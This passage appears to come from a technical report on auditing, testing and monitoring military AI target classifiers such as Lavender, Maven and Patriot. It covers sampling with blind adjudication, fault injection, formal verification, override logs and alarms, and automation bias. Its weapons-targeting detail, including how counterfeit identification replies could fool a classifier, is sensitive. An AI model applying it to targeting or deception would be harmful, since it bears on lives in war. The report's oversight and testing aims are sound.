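The Israeli military disputes the description of the system. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts. No public copy of the sample or its scoring rules seems to exist, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

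If the check happened as reported, random selection was a strength. With a sample of 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true accuracy between about 86 and 93 per cent. Even so, a 10 per cent error rate is large for this use. Airwars reports that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets, and 10 per cent of those would be 3,700 people.

The larger uncertainty is what the staff compared the labels with. Common Dreams quotes +972's sources as saying that one typical error involved a phone that had passed to a relative. A checker who read the same phone records would probably make the same mistake and count the label as correct. If the staff relied on those records, the 90 per cent might measure only how often two readings of the same intelligence agreed. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing, so correctly confirming that someone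 was affiliated would not establish that they were a lawful target.

The sample also contained only people whom the system had selected, so it could not show how many operatives the system missed. The figure would no longer apply if the army later lowered the rating needed to mark someone, or if the incoming data got worse. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the model during operations.

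### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars tried to assess the targeting system Maven from its apparent results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because journalist Katrina Manson had reported that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

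| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the last row means 9 strikes before and 32 after, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the share of strikes about a quarter of the time. The increase in total harm is much clearer than any change in the risk from each strike.

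Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, but the new rules were looser. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian harm without Maven.

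The analysis also can't separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI. Suppose the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The looser rules could have caused the whole rise, with Maven having no effect. Maven could also have caused all of it, if it aided a third of the strikes and the share of those that harmed civilians rose to about 35 per cent. Or the looser rules alone might have raised the share to 30 per cent, with Maven bringing it down to 21.

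Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This suitably limited conclusion is a fair reply to claims that it did, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

Casualty counts are also an imperfect measure of misidentification because they include bystanders near correctly identified targets and omit misidentified targets that nobody reported. Airwars builds its Somalia records from official statements, news reports, social media and released military documents (The Intercept, 2020), so its counts also depend on how closely people were watching. A stronger study would use strike records that show whether Maven was involved and include a comparison area where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was not yet in use.

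### A protocol for sampling and blind adjudication

In blind adjudication, the people who decide what an object was don't know what the source or the classifier called it. An audit could combine this with random sampling in six steps.

1. The auditors list every object the classifier handled in a fixed period, including agreements and objects that nobody attacked. Each track or building counts once.
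2. They divide the list into groups and sample each at random, at a rate they record. With the 1,000 objects above, they might take all 50 disagreements and 300 of the 950 agreements, with attacked and spared objects in separate groups.
3. A collection team gathers evidence that came from neither the source nor the classifier, such as airport landing records, dated photographs and interviews. It spends the same effort on every case and notes where each item originated.
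4. A separate person removes both labels and, where possible, any sign of whether an attack took place. A photograph of a crater gives this away, so pictures from before the attack are better.
5. Two adjudicators independently record an identity, their confidence and the evidence they relied on. They may answer "undetermined". A third person, also blind to the labels, settles disagreements.
6. Only then do the auditors reveal the labels, weight each group by its sampling rate and calculate the measures they chose in advance.

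Adjudicators also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. If adjudicators wrongly judged 2 per cent of the 950 agreements, they would report about 48 shared errors instead of 30. The auditors can estimate the adjudicators' error rate by mixing in cases whose identity they know for certain.

Undetermined cases can matter even more. Suppose the adjudicators find 9 errors among the 300 agreements and can't decide another 15. The classifier's accuracy is about 96 per cent if the labels in all 15 were right, and 91 per cent if they were all wrong. The report should give both figures. Dropping the 15 would assume that they resemble the cases with good evidence, but the classifier may well have mislabelled buildings that the adjudicators found hard to identify.

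Reviewing 350 cases would take 700 working days if each case needs one day to collect the evidence and half a day for each of two adjudicators. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had 40 staff at the beginning of 2025 and nine at the end. Forty people could finish the review in under four weeks, while nine would need almost 16. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, and officials told Turse that its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

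## Testing the classifier before use

Testers choose the objects in a test, so they know what each one is and don't have to work it out afterwards. The hard part is choosing cases that will expose harmful overrides, including kinds that nobody has yet seen in service.

### Deriving the unsafe overrides

One way to find such cases is a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It comes from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, as does the method McCarthy used to analyze the Tornado shootdown, but analysts apply STPA before an accident instead of after one.

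The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a friendly crew, and the situations that could lead to them, such as a hostile label on a friendly aircraft. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. In a missile battery, for example, headquarters sets the criteria, the classifier sets the symbol, and the crew decides whether to fire. For each action in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. For an override of a friendly reply, these might be:

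| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It happens when it shouldn't | The classifier replaces "friend" with "missile" despite a genuine reply |
| It doesn't happen when it should | The classifier keeps "friend" after receiving a counterfeit reply |
| It happens too early or too late | The classifier shows "missile" before a reply has had time to arrive |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The classifier ignores a transponder for minutes after one garbled reply |

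Next, the analysts look for conditions that could produce each example. A classifier might show "missile" too early because the data link delayed the reply, or because the software stores "no reply" and "not yet queried" as the same value. The second condition is plausible because the missile symbol appeared before the battery sent its query in the Ministry of Defence's account of the Tornado. The analysts turn each condition into a requirement, such as "silence doesn't count as evidence until the battery has sent a query and waited long enough for an answer", and testers then check whether the classifier meets it.

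STPA can find failures in which every component works as designed. In one such failure, the Tornado met Patriot's broad missile criteria. But the method gives no probabilities, and it relies on the analysts' imagination. The engineers who reviewed the A330's software never considered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. An STPA team might have missed that too, although the last row of the table would have prompted them to ask what happens when the software starts accepting data from a source again.

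### Injecting faults into the identification

In fault injection, testers take a recorded or simulated track of a known object and deliberately damage its identification data.

| Fault | What the testers do | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Delete the reply, or disconnect the receiver | Distinguish a silent aircraft from a dead receiver |
| Late | Delay the reply | Match it to where the aircraft was when it answered |
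| Stale | Freeze the IFF picture, or supply an old database entry | Show the age of the data and stop treating it as current |
| Contradictory | Pair a friendly reply with a hostile label from another unit | Report the conflict |
| Wrong track | Swap the replies of two aircraft flying close together | Report that the match is uncertain |

A delay of little more than half a second can make the software discard a genuine friendly reply. In the earlier gating example, the standard deviation along the radar beam was 50 metres and the gate was 9.21, so the tracker drops any report more than about 152 metres from the prediction in that direction. An aircraft flying towards the radar at 250 metres a second covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, so the tracker can drop a reply delayed by longer than that if the software compares it with the aircraft's current position. Testers who tried only delays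 of 0.1 and 10 seconds would know only that the classifier starts to fail somewhere between the two.

Testers should systematically vary when each fault starts and how long it lasts. Testing every combination of five faults, 20 starting times, ten durations and 50 tracks takes 50,000 runs. At ten seconds per run, 20 computers could finish in about seven hours. Testers should also combine faults, because one power failure can disable two transponder modes at once.

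Some faults appear only when people are part of the test. Jatho and Kroll (2022) describe one in their US Naval Institute essay *Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses the Vincennes shootdown. In their account, the ship's combat system reassigned the airliner's track number to a distant fighter. When someone asked about the old number, an operator correctly answered that it was a fighter and descending. A test of the classifier alone would miss this fault, because each track had the right label. To find it, testers would have to reassign a track number while a crew was discussing that track.

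An enemy can also cause faults deliberately, so tests should include false identifications that are correctly formed and genuine ones that look suspicious. Adding sensors may help less than expected. Jatho and Kroll point out that it gives an enemy more sensors to fool, but also makes the number of possible deceptions grow faster than the number of valid inputs. They consider the best balance an open question.

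### Replaying a case with one input changed

When a classifier gives a wrong label in a test, the testers need to know which source caused it. They first replay the case unchanged to confirm that the software gives the same label again, then change one input at a time.

The earlier Bayesian example had prior odds of 1 to 4,000, a flight profile 500 times more likely for a missile, and a missing reply 20 times more likely for a missile. Four replays would give these results:

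| Replay | Odds, hostile to friendly | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| The battery never sent a query | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| A valid friendly reply arrived | 1 to 760 | 0.13% |
| The flight profile fitted both kinds of object equally well | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |

Changing either the flight profile or the missing reply changes the label, so both were necessary for the object to be labeled "hostile". An audit that attributed this only to the missing reply would be incomplete.

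Changing one input at a time can also fail to reveal a cause. Suppose a second unit repeats the first unit's radar report and the software counts it again, raising the odds to 1,250 to 1. Removing either report alone still leaves odds of 2.5 to 1, so the label stays "hostile" and neither report appears to matter. Removing both lowers the odds to 1 to 200. Testers should therefore also remove inputs that might share an origin as a group.

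The altered case has to be physically possible. If testers halve an aircraft's speed but leave its positions unchanged, the software may reject the track as corrupt, and they won't learn how speed affects the classification. A system that includes a language model may give different answers to the same input, so testers need to run each version of the case many times.

A recording also stops being reliable once the new label would have changed what people did. If the replay shows "unknown" instead of "missile", a real crew might have sent another query, and the recording doesn't contain the aircraft's answer. Testers can trust the replay up to that point but need a simulator to continue.

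### Relations that must always hold

Metamorphic tests check how the output changes when the input changes, so testers can use them even on recordings of objects that nobody ever identified. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. For a target classifier, suitable relations might include:

- Adding a valid friendly reply never raises the hostile score.
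- Receiving the same message twice has the same effect as receiving it once.
- Changing a track's number leaves its label unchanged.
- Reversing the order in which a search tool returns two files leaves the identity unchanged.

With 10,000 recorded tracks, the first three relations alone give up to 30,000 tests, none of which requires knowing what any object actually was. The second relation would expose double counting, and the fourth would expose the order effect that Yang and colleagues found in language models.

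The relations need careful wording. A Bayesian classifier satisfies the first relation as long as friends are more likely to send a genuine reply than enemies are to send a counterfeit. But if its table for heavy jamming gives friends only a 20 per cent chance of replying and hostile objects a 30 per cent chance of sending a counterfeit, a reply multiplies the odds of "hostile" by 1.5. Those figures could be a mistake, or a sensible response to an enemy known to be copying replies. The designers have to decide which, and then define "valid" accordingly, for example as a reply that uses the current key, arrives on time and fits only one track.

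A useless classifier can also satisfy every relation. One that gave every object a hostile score of 90 would pass all four. Metamorphic tests find inconsistent behaviour, so they add to tests on known objects but can't replace them.

### Proving a rule

Thirty thousand tests can all pass and still miss the one combination that fails. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to establish whether a property holds for every input in a stated range. The first relation could be written as:

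for every track x in X that has no valid reply: s(x with a valid reply) ≤ s(x)

Here s is the hostile score, and X is the set of all tracks within stated limits, such as speeds up to 2,000 metres a second and heights up to 30,000 metres. Only the track's reply changes.

Suppose a simple classifier applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If there is a valid reply but another track is within 500 metres, the score is 50, because the reply might belong to the other aircraft.
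2. If there is a valid reply, the score is 10.
3. If the object is fast and diving steeply, the score is 90.
4. Otherwise, the score is 20.

A program called a solver searches for a track that breaks the property. Here it would find a slow, level aircraft with another 300 metres away, where the first aircraft scores 20 without a reply and 50 with one. Testers can run this counterexample through the real software to confirm the fault. One repair is to make rule 1 return the lower of 50 and the score without the reply. The solver then finds no counterexample, which proves the property for every track in X.

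But the property doesn't rule out the override that most worries auditors. If someone moved rule 3 to the top, a fast, diving aircraft would score 90 with or without a reply. The property would still hold because the reply didn't raise the score, even though the classifier had ignored a valid friendly reply. Auditors need another property to rule this out, such as "an object with a valid reply never scores above 50 unless the software has recorded specific evidence of deception".

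Neural networks are harder to verify. Many consist of units that are either on or off, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex on networks of that size, built for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved several properties and found a counterexample to another. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but a typical result for an image classifier shows only that no small change to the pixels of one picture alters its label. A tool can't prove that the network recognises every school, because nobody can define mathematically what counts as a picture of a school.

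A network that combines a few numbers, such as speed, height and whether there was a reply, is a more realistic candidate. Its designers can also avoid a difficult proof by first calculating the score without the reply, then allowing a valid reply only to reduce it.

Even a correct proof applies only to the mathematical model the solver examined. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could make a network misclassify inputs that a verifier had declared safe. Incorrect inputs are a more serious limitation for target identification. If an enemy's copied reply passes the validity check, the classifier may lower an attacker's hostile score without violating the property. If the ship's equipment loses a genuine reply, as may have happened on Gettysburg, the software treats the track as having no reply, and the property does not apply.

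### Simulators, real equipment and live exercises

Simulators can run thousands of engagements overnight, including missile attacks that would be too dangerous to stage, but their sensors fail only in ways that somebody has programmed. Hardware tests connect the real receivers, data links and computers to artificial signals, and can reveal delays and incompatible message formats. Live exercises add real weather, aircraft and tired crews, but they are expensive and produce few test cases.

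Results can differ between these stages, as Stroscher and Schneider found with live data. Dougherty described a programme that collected a library of target images at great expense, then changed the sensor between development and production. The recognition software did worse with the new sensor because the library no longer matched it.

Testers can estimate the gap between simulated and live results by reproducing live cases in the simulator. Suppose they fly 50 varied sorties and the classifier gives the same labels in the simulator as in the air. By the rule of three, the two could still disagree on up to 6 per cent of such sorties. That level of agreement may be enough to find design faults, but it can't support a claim that harmful overrides are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

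Exercises can also be easier than war. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has run a series of them called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, teams used commercial satellite pictures and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In a war, an inflatable tank is a decoy, and calling it a tank would be a mistake. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the corps used the exercises to develop the Maven Smart System. This was probably a good way to build usable software for soldiers, but exercises that shape a system don't test it independently. NGA, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, describes a four-day trial with the same corps of a prototype that detects objects in video and photographs. Four days is enough to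 find out whether a tool works at all, but not how it fails on rare objects.

Live tests find faults that people hadn't planned for. The journalist Katrina Manson described one in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). An experimental boat under tow accidentally switched to autonomous mode, overturned the towing boat and headed for its captain in the water. The testers stopped and introduced new safety procedures.

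The test should also include the crew. Jatho and Kroll imagine a recognition system that is right 98 per cent of the time and a trained human who is right 88 per cent of the time. Under fire, the human has little reason to question the system, even when it is wrong. They recommend testing people and machine together, because separate scores don't measure how the two will perform as a team.

### Official rules and the people to apply them

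US policy already calls for much of this. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions, including against adversaries who adapt, and retesting after the system changes. The directive may not apply to planning software that only recommends targets. A separate manual, DoDM 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

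Testing rules can exist without the methods or staff to carry them out. In 2023, 18 years after Dougherty's panel asked for an independent certifier, a National Academies study found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. An analysis published by the Republic of Agora (2025) argued that the Pentagon had done little to identify and reduce AI errors systematically, and was not on course to develop tools for predicting the effects of AI in sensitive combat decisions. According to a March 2026 Brennan Center for Justice report, as relayed by the discussion site SoylentNews, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office. If so, the military has been cutting the staff best placed to test AI while expanding its use.

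### How accuracy changes with conditions

Dougherty's study contains some of the most detailed public figures on recognition accuracy, although they date from 2005. Independent evaluators tested software from several developers on radar images of 12 kinds of target and 15 kinds of other vehicle. The software could be set to find more targets or to raise fewer false alarms.

| | Set to detect 90% of targets | Set to detect 50% of targets |
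|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the background | 1 per square kilometre | 0.02 per square kilometre |
| Targets given the right type | 85% | 95% |
| Non-targets labelled as targets | 50% | 10% |

The software was much better at telling targets apart than at recognising that a vehicle was not a target. With the sensitive setting, it labelled 90 per cent of target-sized civilian, industrial and allied vehicles as targets. In an area with ten targets and 1,000 other vehicles, software with the 50 per cent error rate would label nine of the targets and 500 of the other vehicles as targets. A buyer who saw only the 85 per cent figure would not know this. Dougherty wrote that most developers failed to examine the problem and that the surest remedy was to train the software on more non-target vehicles.

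The study also warned that weather, terrain, camouflage and unfamiliar versions of a target could reduce performance. Jatho and Kroll explain that a model trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that distortion without improving on any other. Good results in rain are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on images with electrical noise or missing parts.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024 and are now old. In tests, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a news summary by DeepLearning.AI. Its training data emphasised deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. An earlier report, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, cited Defense One for an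 accuracy of about 80 per cent a week after combat trials began. The lower figure in 2024 doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the earlier trials used drone video to find people, vehicles and types of building, and the two tests may have differed in almost every other way too.

The war in Ukraine shows that a change of setting can matter. Manson says that when Russia invaded in 2022, the algorithms that American forces were using were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles. But every retrained model is a new classifier that could have lost an ability the old one had. A stored set of fault-injection and metamorphic tests can also run overnight, so even a rushed update can be tested before use.

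Newer figures are scarce. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* says that algorithms trained in one environment still fail in another, but it isn't independent confirmation because the programme is also based on Manson's reporting. Manson told Bateman that automatic recognition on board autonomous drones had not been successful, and that the Maven algorithms adapted for them could only sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. SoylentNews relays a claim that research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, put "AI-assisted targeting error propagation" at 25 per cent under variable conditions. Without a definition of that phrase, the figure can't be treated as a rate of misidentification.

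None of these figures measures overrides. Recognising a tank in a picture is also easier than working out what a building is used for. C4ISRNET's *Differentiating a port from a shipyard is a new kind of problem* (2018) reported that a Lockheed Martin algorithm confused ports and shipyards 56 per cent of the time. A school in a former naval compound is similarly hard to identify, because the relevant differences are small and the buildings may not have changed at all.

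A test that counts only detections can also score a misidentification as a success. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The driver's surviving companion, Barakat, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The case counts as a successful detection whoever was in the vehicle, but it can't be scored as an identification until somebody establishes who they were.

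### Limiting use to tested conditions

Critics of testing can fairly object that war is too varied for any test programme to cover. Ten conditions, such as visibility, jamming and traffic, with five levels each make almost ten million combinations, and an enemy will try to create conditions that are not among them. Jatho and Kroll add that a system facing something outside its known patterns will still give an answer, even though nothing supports it.

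Testers can argue that they don't need to test every condition if the classifier is allowed to override only in those they tested. A permit might let it replace a database label only when the image was taken in daylight, is less than 30 days old and shows a building type included in the test. It might let the classifier reject an IFF reply only when the battery's own receiver has just passed a check. Outside those limits, the software would show the conflict but keep the identification from the sensor or database. Dougherty recommended similar restrictions in 2005, including a short list of targets, a less sensitive setting and a human working with the system.

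This reply is convincing for conditions that the software can measure, such as the age of a picture or the state of a receiver. It is weaker for conditions that nobody can measure at the time, such as a new enemy tactic, which won't trigger a limit based on weather. Keeping the source's identification of the target isn't always safe either, since the source was wrong at Minab.

Limits can also rest on assumptions that themselves need testing. Manson describes an argument that recognition errors matter less in a defined area of sea during a war, because civilian ships will have had time to leave and anything still there can count as hostile. The algorithm then only has to detect that something is present. But a ship is then identified as hostile almost entirely because it is inside the area, so a fishing boat with a broken radio would count as an enemy vessel however well the classifier had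 performed in tests.

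## Monitoring, human review and records in service

Limits on a classifier's use protect people only if someone checks that units follow them and that the classifier still behaves as it did in tests. Both checks depend on records made at the time. For example, the public account of the Tornado shootdown does not make clear whether the software had already taken the missing IFF reply into account when the missile symbol appeared, which a few lines of timestamped data would settle.

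### What to record

For each override, an auditor needs enough data to reconstruct the decision and find out what became of it.

| Record | What it helps an auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Original source data, with times | Whether a reply or database entry arrived, and when |
| Health of sensors and receivers | Whether a missing reply meant anything |
| Track history, including merges and swaps | Which object the evidence belonged to |
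| The rejected identity, with the reason or score | Whether the software overrode the source, and how |
| Versions of the software, settings and databases | Which classifier made the decision |
| What the operator's screen displayed | What the crew could have known |
| What the operator did | Whether anyone challenged the label |
| The later finding, with its evidence | Whether the override was harmful |

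Suppose a battery displays two friendly fighters as missiles on the same night. The crew holds fire both times, and the log contains these entries:

| Log entry | Track 41 | Track 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery sends query | 21:04:10.0 | 21:31:52.0 |
| Receiver gets a valid friendly reply | 21:04:10.1 | 21:31:52.1 |
| Software attaches the reply to | Track 41 | Track 59, 400 metres away |
| Identity the classifier receives | Friend | None |
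| Prior odds, hostile to friendly | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability of hostile | 84% | 99.99% |
| Symbol on the screen | Missile | Missile |
| Later finding, from landing records | Friendly fighter | Friendly fighter |

Track 41 is a harmful override because the classifier received the friendly reply but gave other evidence more weight. Track 58 is a lost identification because the aircraft replied correctly, but the software assigned the reply to a neighbouring aircraft.

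The two errors need different repairs. The classifier started from even odds, which is far too high a prior near a friendly air base. With the prior of 1 to 4,000 used earlier, the probability for track 41 falls to 0.13 per cent, and the missile symbol disappears. For track 58 it falls only to 71 per cent, so that fighter would still appear as a missile until engineers fixed how the software matches replies to tracks. Engineers who had only a log of final labels would see two identical errors, and might close both cases after correcting only the prior.

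All timestamps in the log have to come from one clock. If the receiver's clock runs a second ahead of the tracker's, an auditor can't tell whether a reply came before or after the label changed. The log should also copy the displayed symbol from the console itself, because it may differ from what the classifier sent.

Limited storage is a weak reason to leave data out of the log. If the system records 5 kilobytes every four seconds for each track, and a battery follows 1,000 tracks a day for ten minutes each, the log grows by 750 megabytes a day, and a year of it fits on a laptop. Raw radar signals take up far more space, so the system might keep them only for the minute or two around each override.

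The system should log not only the classifier's overrides but also the cases where it agrees with the sensor or database. Otherwise, nobody can look for wrong identifications that it failed to correct. Neither the unit nor the manufacturer should be able to edit the log afterwards, since either might be blamed for what is in it.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the classifier runs on live data and records the labels it would have given, but the crew never sees them and no other system acts on them. This makes it easy to collect examples of overrides that would have caused harm if the crew or another system had acted on them.

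Suppose a battery near a friendly air base tracks 500 aircraft a day. After 60 days it has 30,000 tracks. If the shadow classifier made no harmful overrides, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 10,000, assuming the tracks are independent. They won't be entirely, because the same crews fly the same routes every day. But landing records make it easy to identify nearly all the aircraft. The classifier's labels also can't affect which objects survive to be identified, so shadow operation avoids much of the problem of selective labels.

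*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, which people attributed to classification and identification problems in the Patriot system's automatic mode. Shadow records from the following twelve years could have shown how often such problems occurred.

Running the classifier in shadow mode during peacetime reveals little about how it would label attackers, because none are present. It also can't show how a crew would react to the labels, which are hidden from it. A unit might therefore need a second stage in which the crew sees the classifier's objections, but the sensor or database identification stays on the screen until a person changes it.

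### Alarms on the override rate

The classifier in the earlier example overrode 189 of 10,000 identifications. A unit that handles 1,000 identifications a day would expect about 19 overrides a day, with a standard deviation of a little over 4. An alarm set at three standard deviations either side of the mean would sound at 32 or more overrides, or at 5 or fewer. Even if nothing changed, it would sound about once a year by chance.

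This alarm would probably sound on the first day if the override rate doubled, but it is poor at catching slow changes. If the rate rose by a quarter, to about 24 a day, the alarm would sound on only about one day in 18. A fortnightly total is better at catching slow changes, because the expected count is 265 with a standard deviation of 16, and a rise of a quarter would take it to about 331. Units should probably use both the daily alarm and the fortnightly total.

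When an alarm goes off, the unit still has to find the cause. More overrides may mean that the classifier has got worse, or that an enemy has begun to counterfeit friendly replies and the classifier is catching them. A sudden drop should also be investigated, because a classifier that has lost its radar feed may stop overriding anything. The total can also stay steady while one kind of override rises and another falls. Overrides that favour engagement despite a valid friendly reply should be so rare that each one gets its own review.

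Monitoring the sources also helps. Suppose a unit knows from flight schedules that 200 aircraft passing each day are friendly, and 10 of them normally fail to reply. If 40 fail one day, the most likely cause is a fault in the unit's own receiver. Until it is repaired, the classifier will give too much weight to missing replies. This kind of check might have warned the crew of Gettysburg, who did not know that their IFF was failing.

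### After an update

Software needs retesting after retraining and after less obvious changes, such as a new prior, a new set of IFF codes, a refreshed target database or an extra data link.

The quickest way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same recent recordings. If they disagree on 60 of 30,000 tracks, reviewers can examine all 60 in a few days. Reviewers should also check a sample of the tracks on which the versions agree, because both may share a fault. The developers should not see all the stored test cases in advance, or they may tune the update to pass them. If the new version passes, it can run in shadow beside the old one, which should stay installed so the unit can go back to it.

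Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. He gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether the errors had become rarer.

### Suspending automatic overrides

US forces suspended parts of Patriot's automation twice in 2003, and Hawley describes what happened each time.

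After the Tornado shootdown, batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was meant to give commanders a chance to check before firing. Then the radar indicated a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

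Hawley also says that there was no ballistic missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a missile. This account conflicts with the Defense Science Board's statement that Patriot misclassified the aircraft, and adds a fourth possibility to the three considered earlier. If Hawley is right, the classifier never overrode the F/A-18's identity, because it labelled the false track and not the aircraft's. Only a log with the original radar data could confirm this.

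The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more friendly-fire incidents, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley thinks that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

The first suspension blocked the launchers and left the automatic decision running behind them, so one ambiguous order undid it. The second was safe for friendly aircraft but removed the defence along with the fault. A better rule would switch off the particular kind of override that has failed and leave the rest working. For example:

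- After one confirmed harmful override of a valid friendly reply toward engagement, every unit with the same software version stops making that kind of override automatically.
- When a receiver fails its self-test, the classifier stops treating silence as evidence.
- When an override-rate alarm sounds and nobody can explain it within an hour, the affected overrides become suggestions.
- After an update, new kinds of override run only in shadow until the checks are complete.

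While automatic overrides are suspended, the system would keep the source's identification and display the classifier's disagreement. The unit should rehearse this, because a crew that has never worked without automatic overrides may do badly the first time. The rule must also specify who can lift the suspension and what evidence that person needs. Otherwise, a commander who is short of defences will be tempted to lift it early.

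### Patriot crews as a safeguard

All this would matter less if operators reliably noticed wrong overrides. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, doubts that they can.

Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Operators had few points at which they could influence the automatic process, short of stopping it.

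After the 1991 war, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, although the automatic mode had made the job harder to do well. Crews drilled set procedures, and an operator who completed the drill counted as ready. Hawley says crews learned to trust the system without question, which he had warned about in an unpublished 1992 paper. The general responsible for air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked for help after the shootdowns.

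A board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His own account may also include some hindsight, since he is describing a failure he had predicted. But the senior warrant officer who helped lead the technical investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

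The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong, and it teaches crews to question its classifications. In 2017, Hawley still considered the training too short and said that operators moved on before they became proficient. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the system didn't alert them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations can build the bias into their procedures. They contrast the Army's use of Patriot, which tended to trust the system, with the Navy's use of Aegis, which tended to trust people. Each approach has its own typical accident, and on Vincennes, which used Aegis,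 the crew misinterpreted a correct track.

Auditors should measure a reviewing crew as they would a classifier, with separate rates for the errors it fixes and the errors it adds. In the 10,000-case example, the classifier left 109 errors. If the crew reverses 60 per cent of the 99 harmful overrides and 30 per cent of the 90 justified ones, 77 errors remain. If it reverses only 20 per cent of the harmful overrides and still reverses 30 per cent of the justified ones, 116 errors remain, seven more than without the review.

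### Experiments with identification advice

Canadian defence researchers studied a rifle-mounted counterpart to the IFF used by missile batteries. Its laser queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply means "friend", but the lack of one is as ambiguous as it is with IFF. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three simulator experiments on how much people relied on the device.

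To tell too much reliance from too little, the researchers measured how often participants correctly shot enemies and how often they wrongly shot friends. From these rates they calculated how ready each participant was to shoot, and compared that with the best possible readiness for a device of that reliability. Someone who shoots too readily when no reply comes is relying too much on the lack of a reply.

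In the first experiment, participants struggled to work out how reliable the device was, and their trust in it did not closely match its accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they relied on it about as much as they should. The second experiment compared the simulated device with features of real prototypes, such as how the user activates the device. These features changed how much people trusted the device but generally not how much they relied on it. The third experiment tested ways to display the reliability, which is relevant to the choice of display below.

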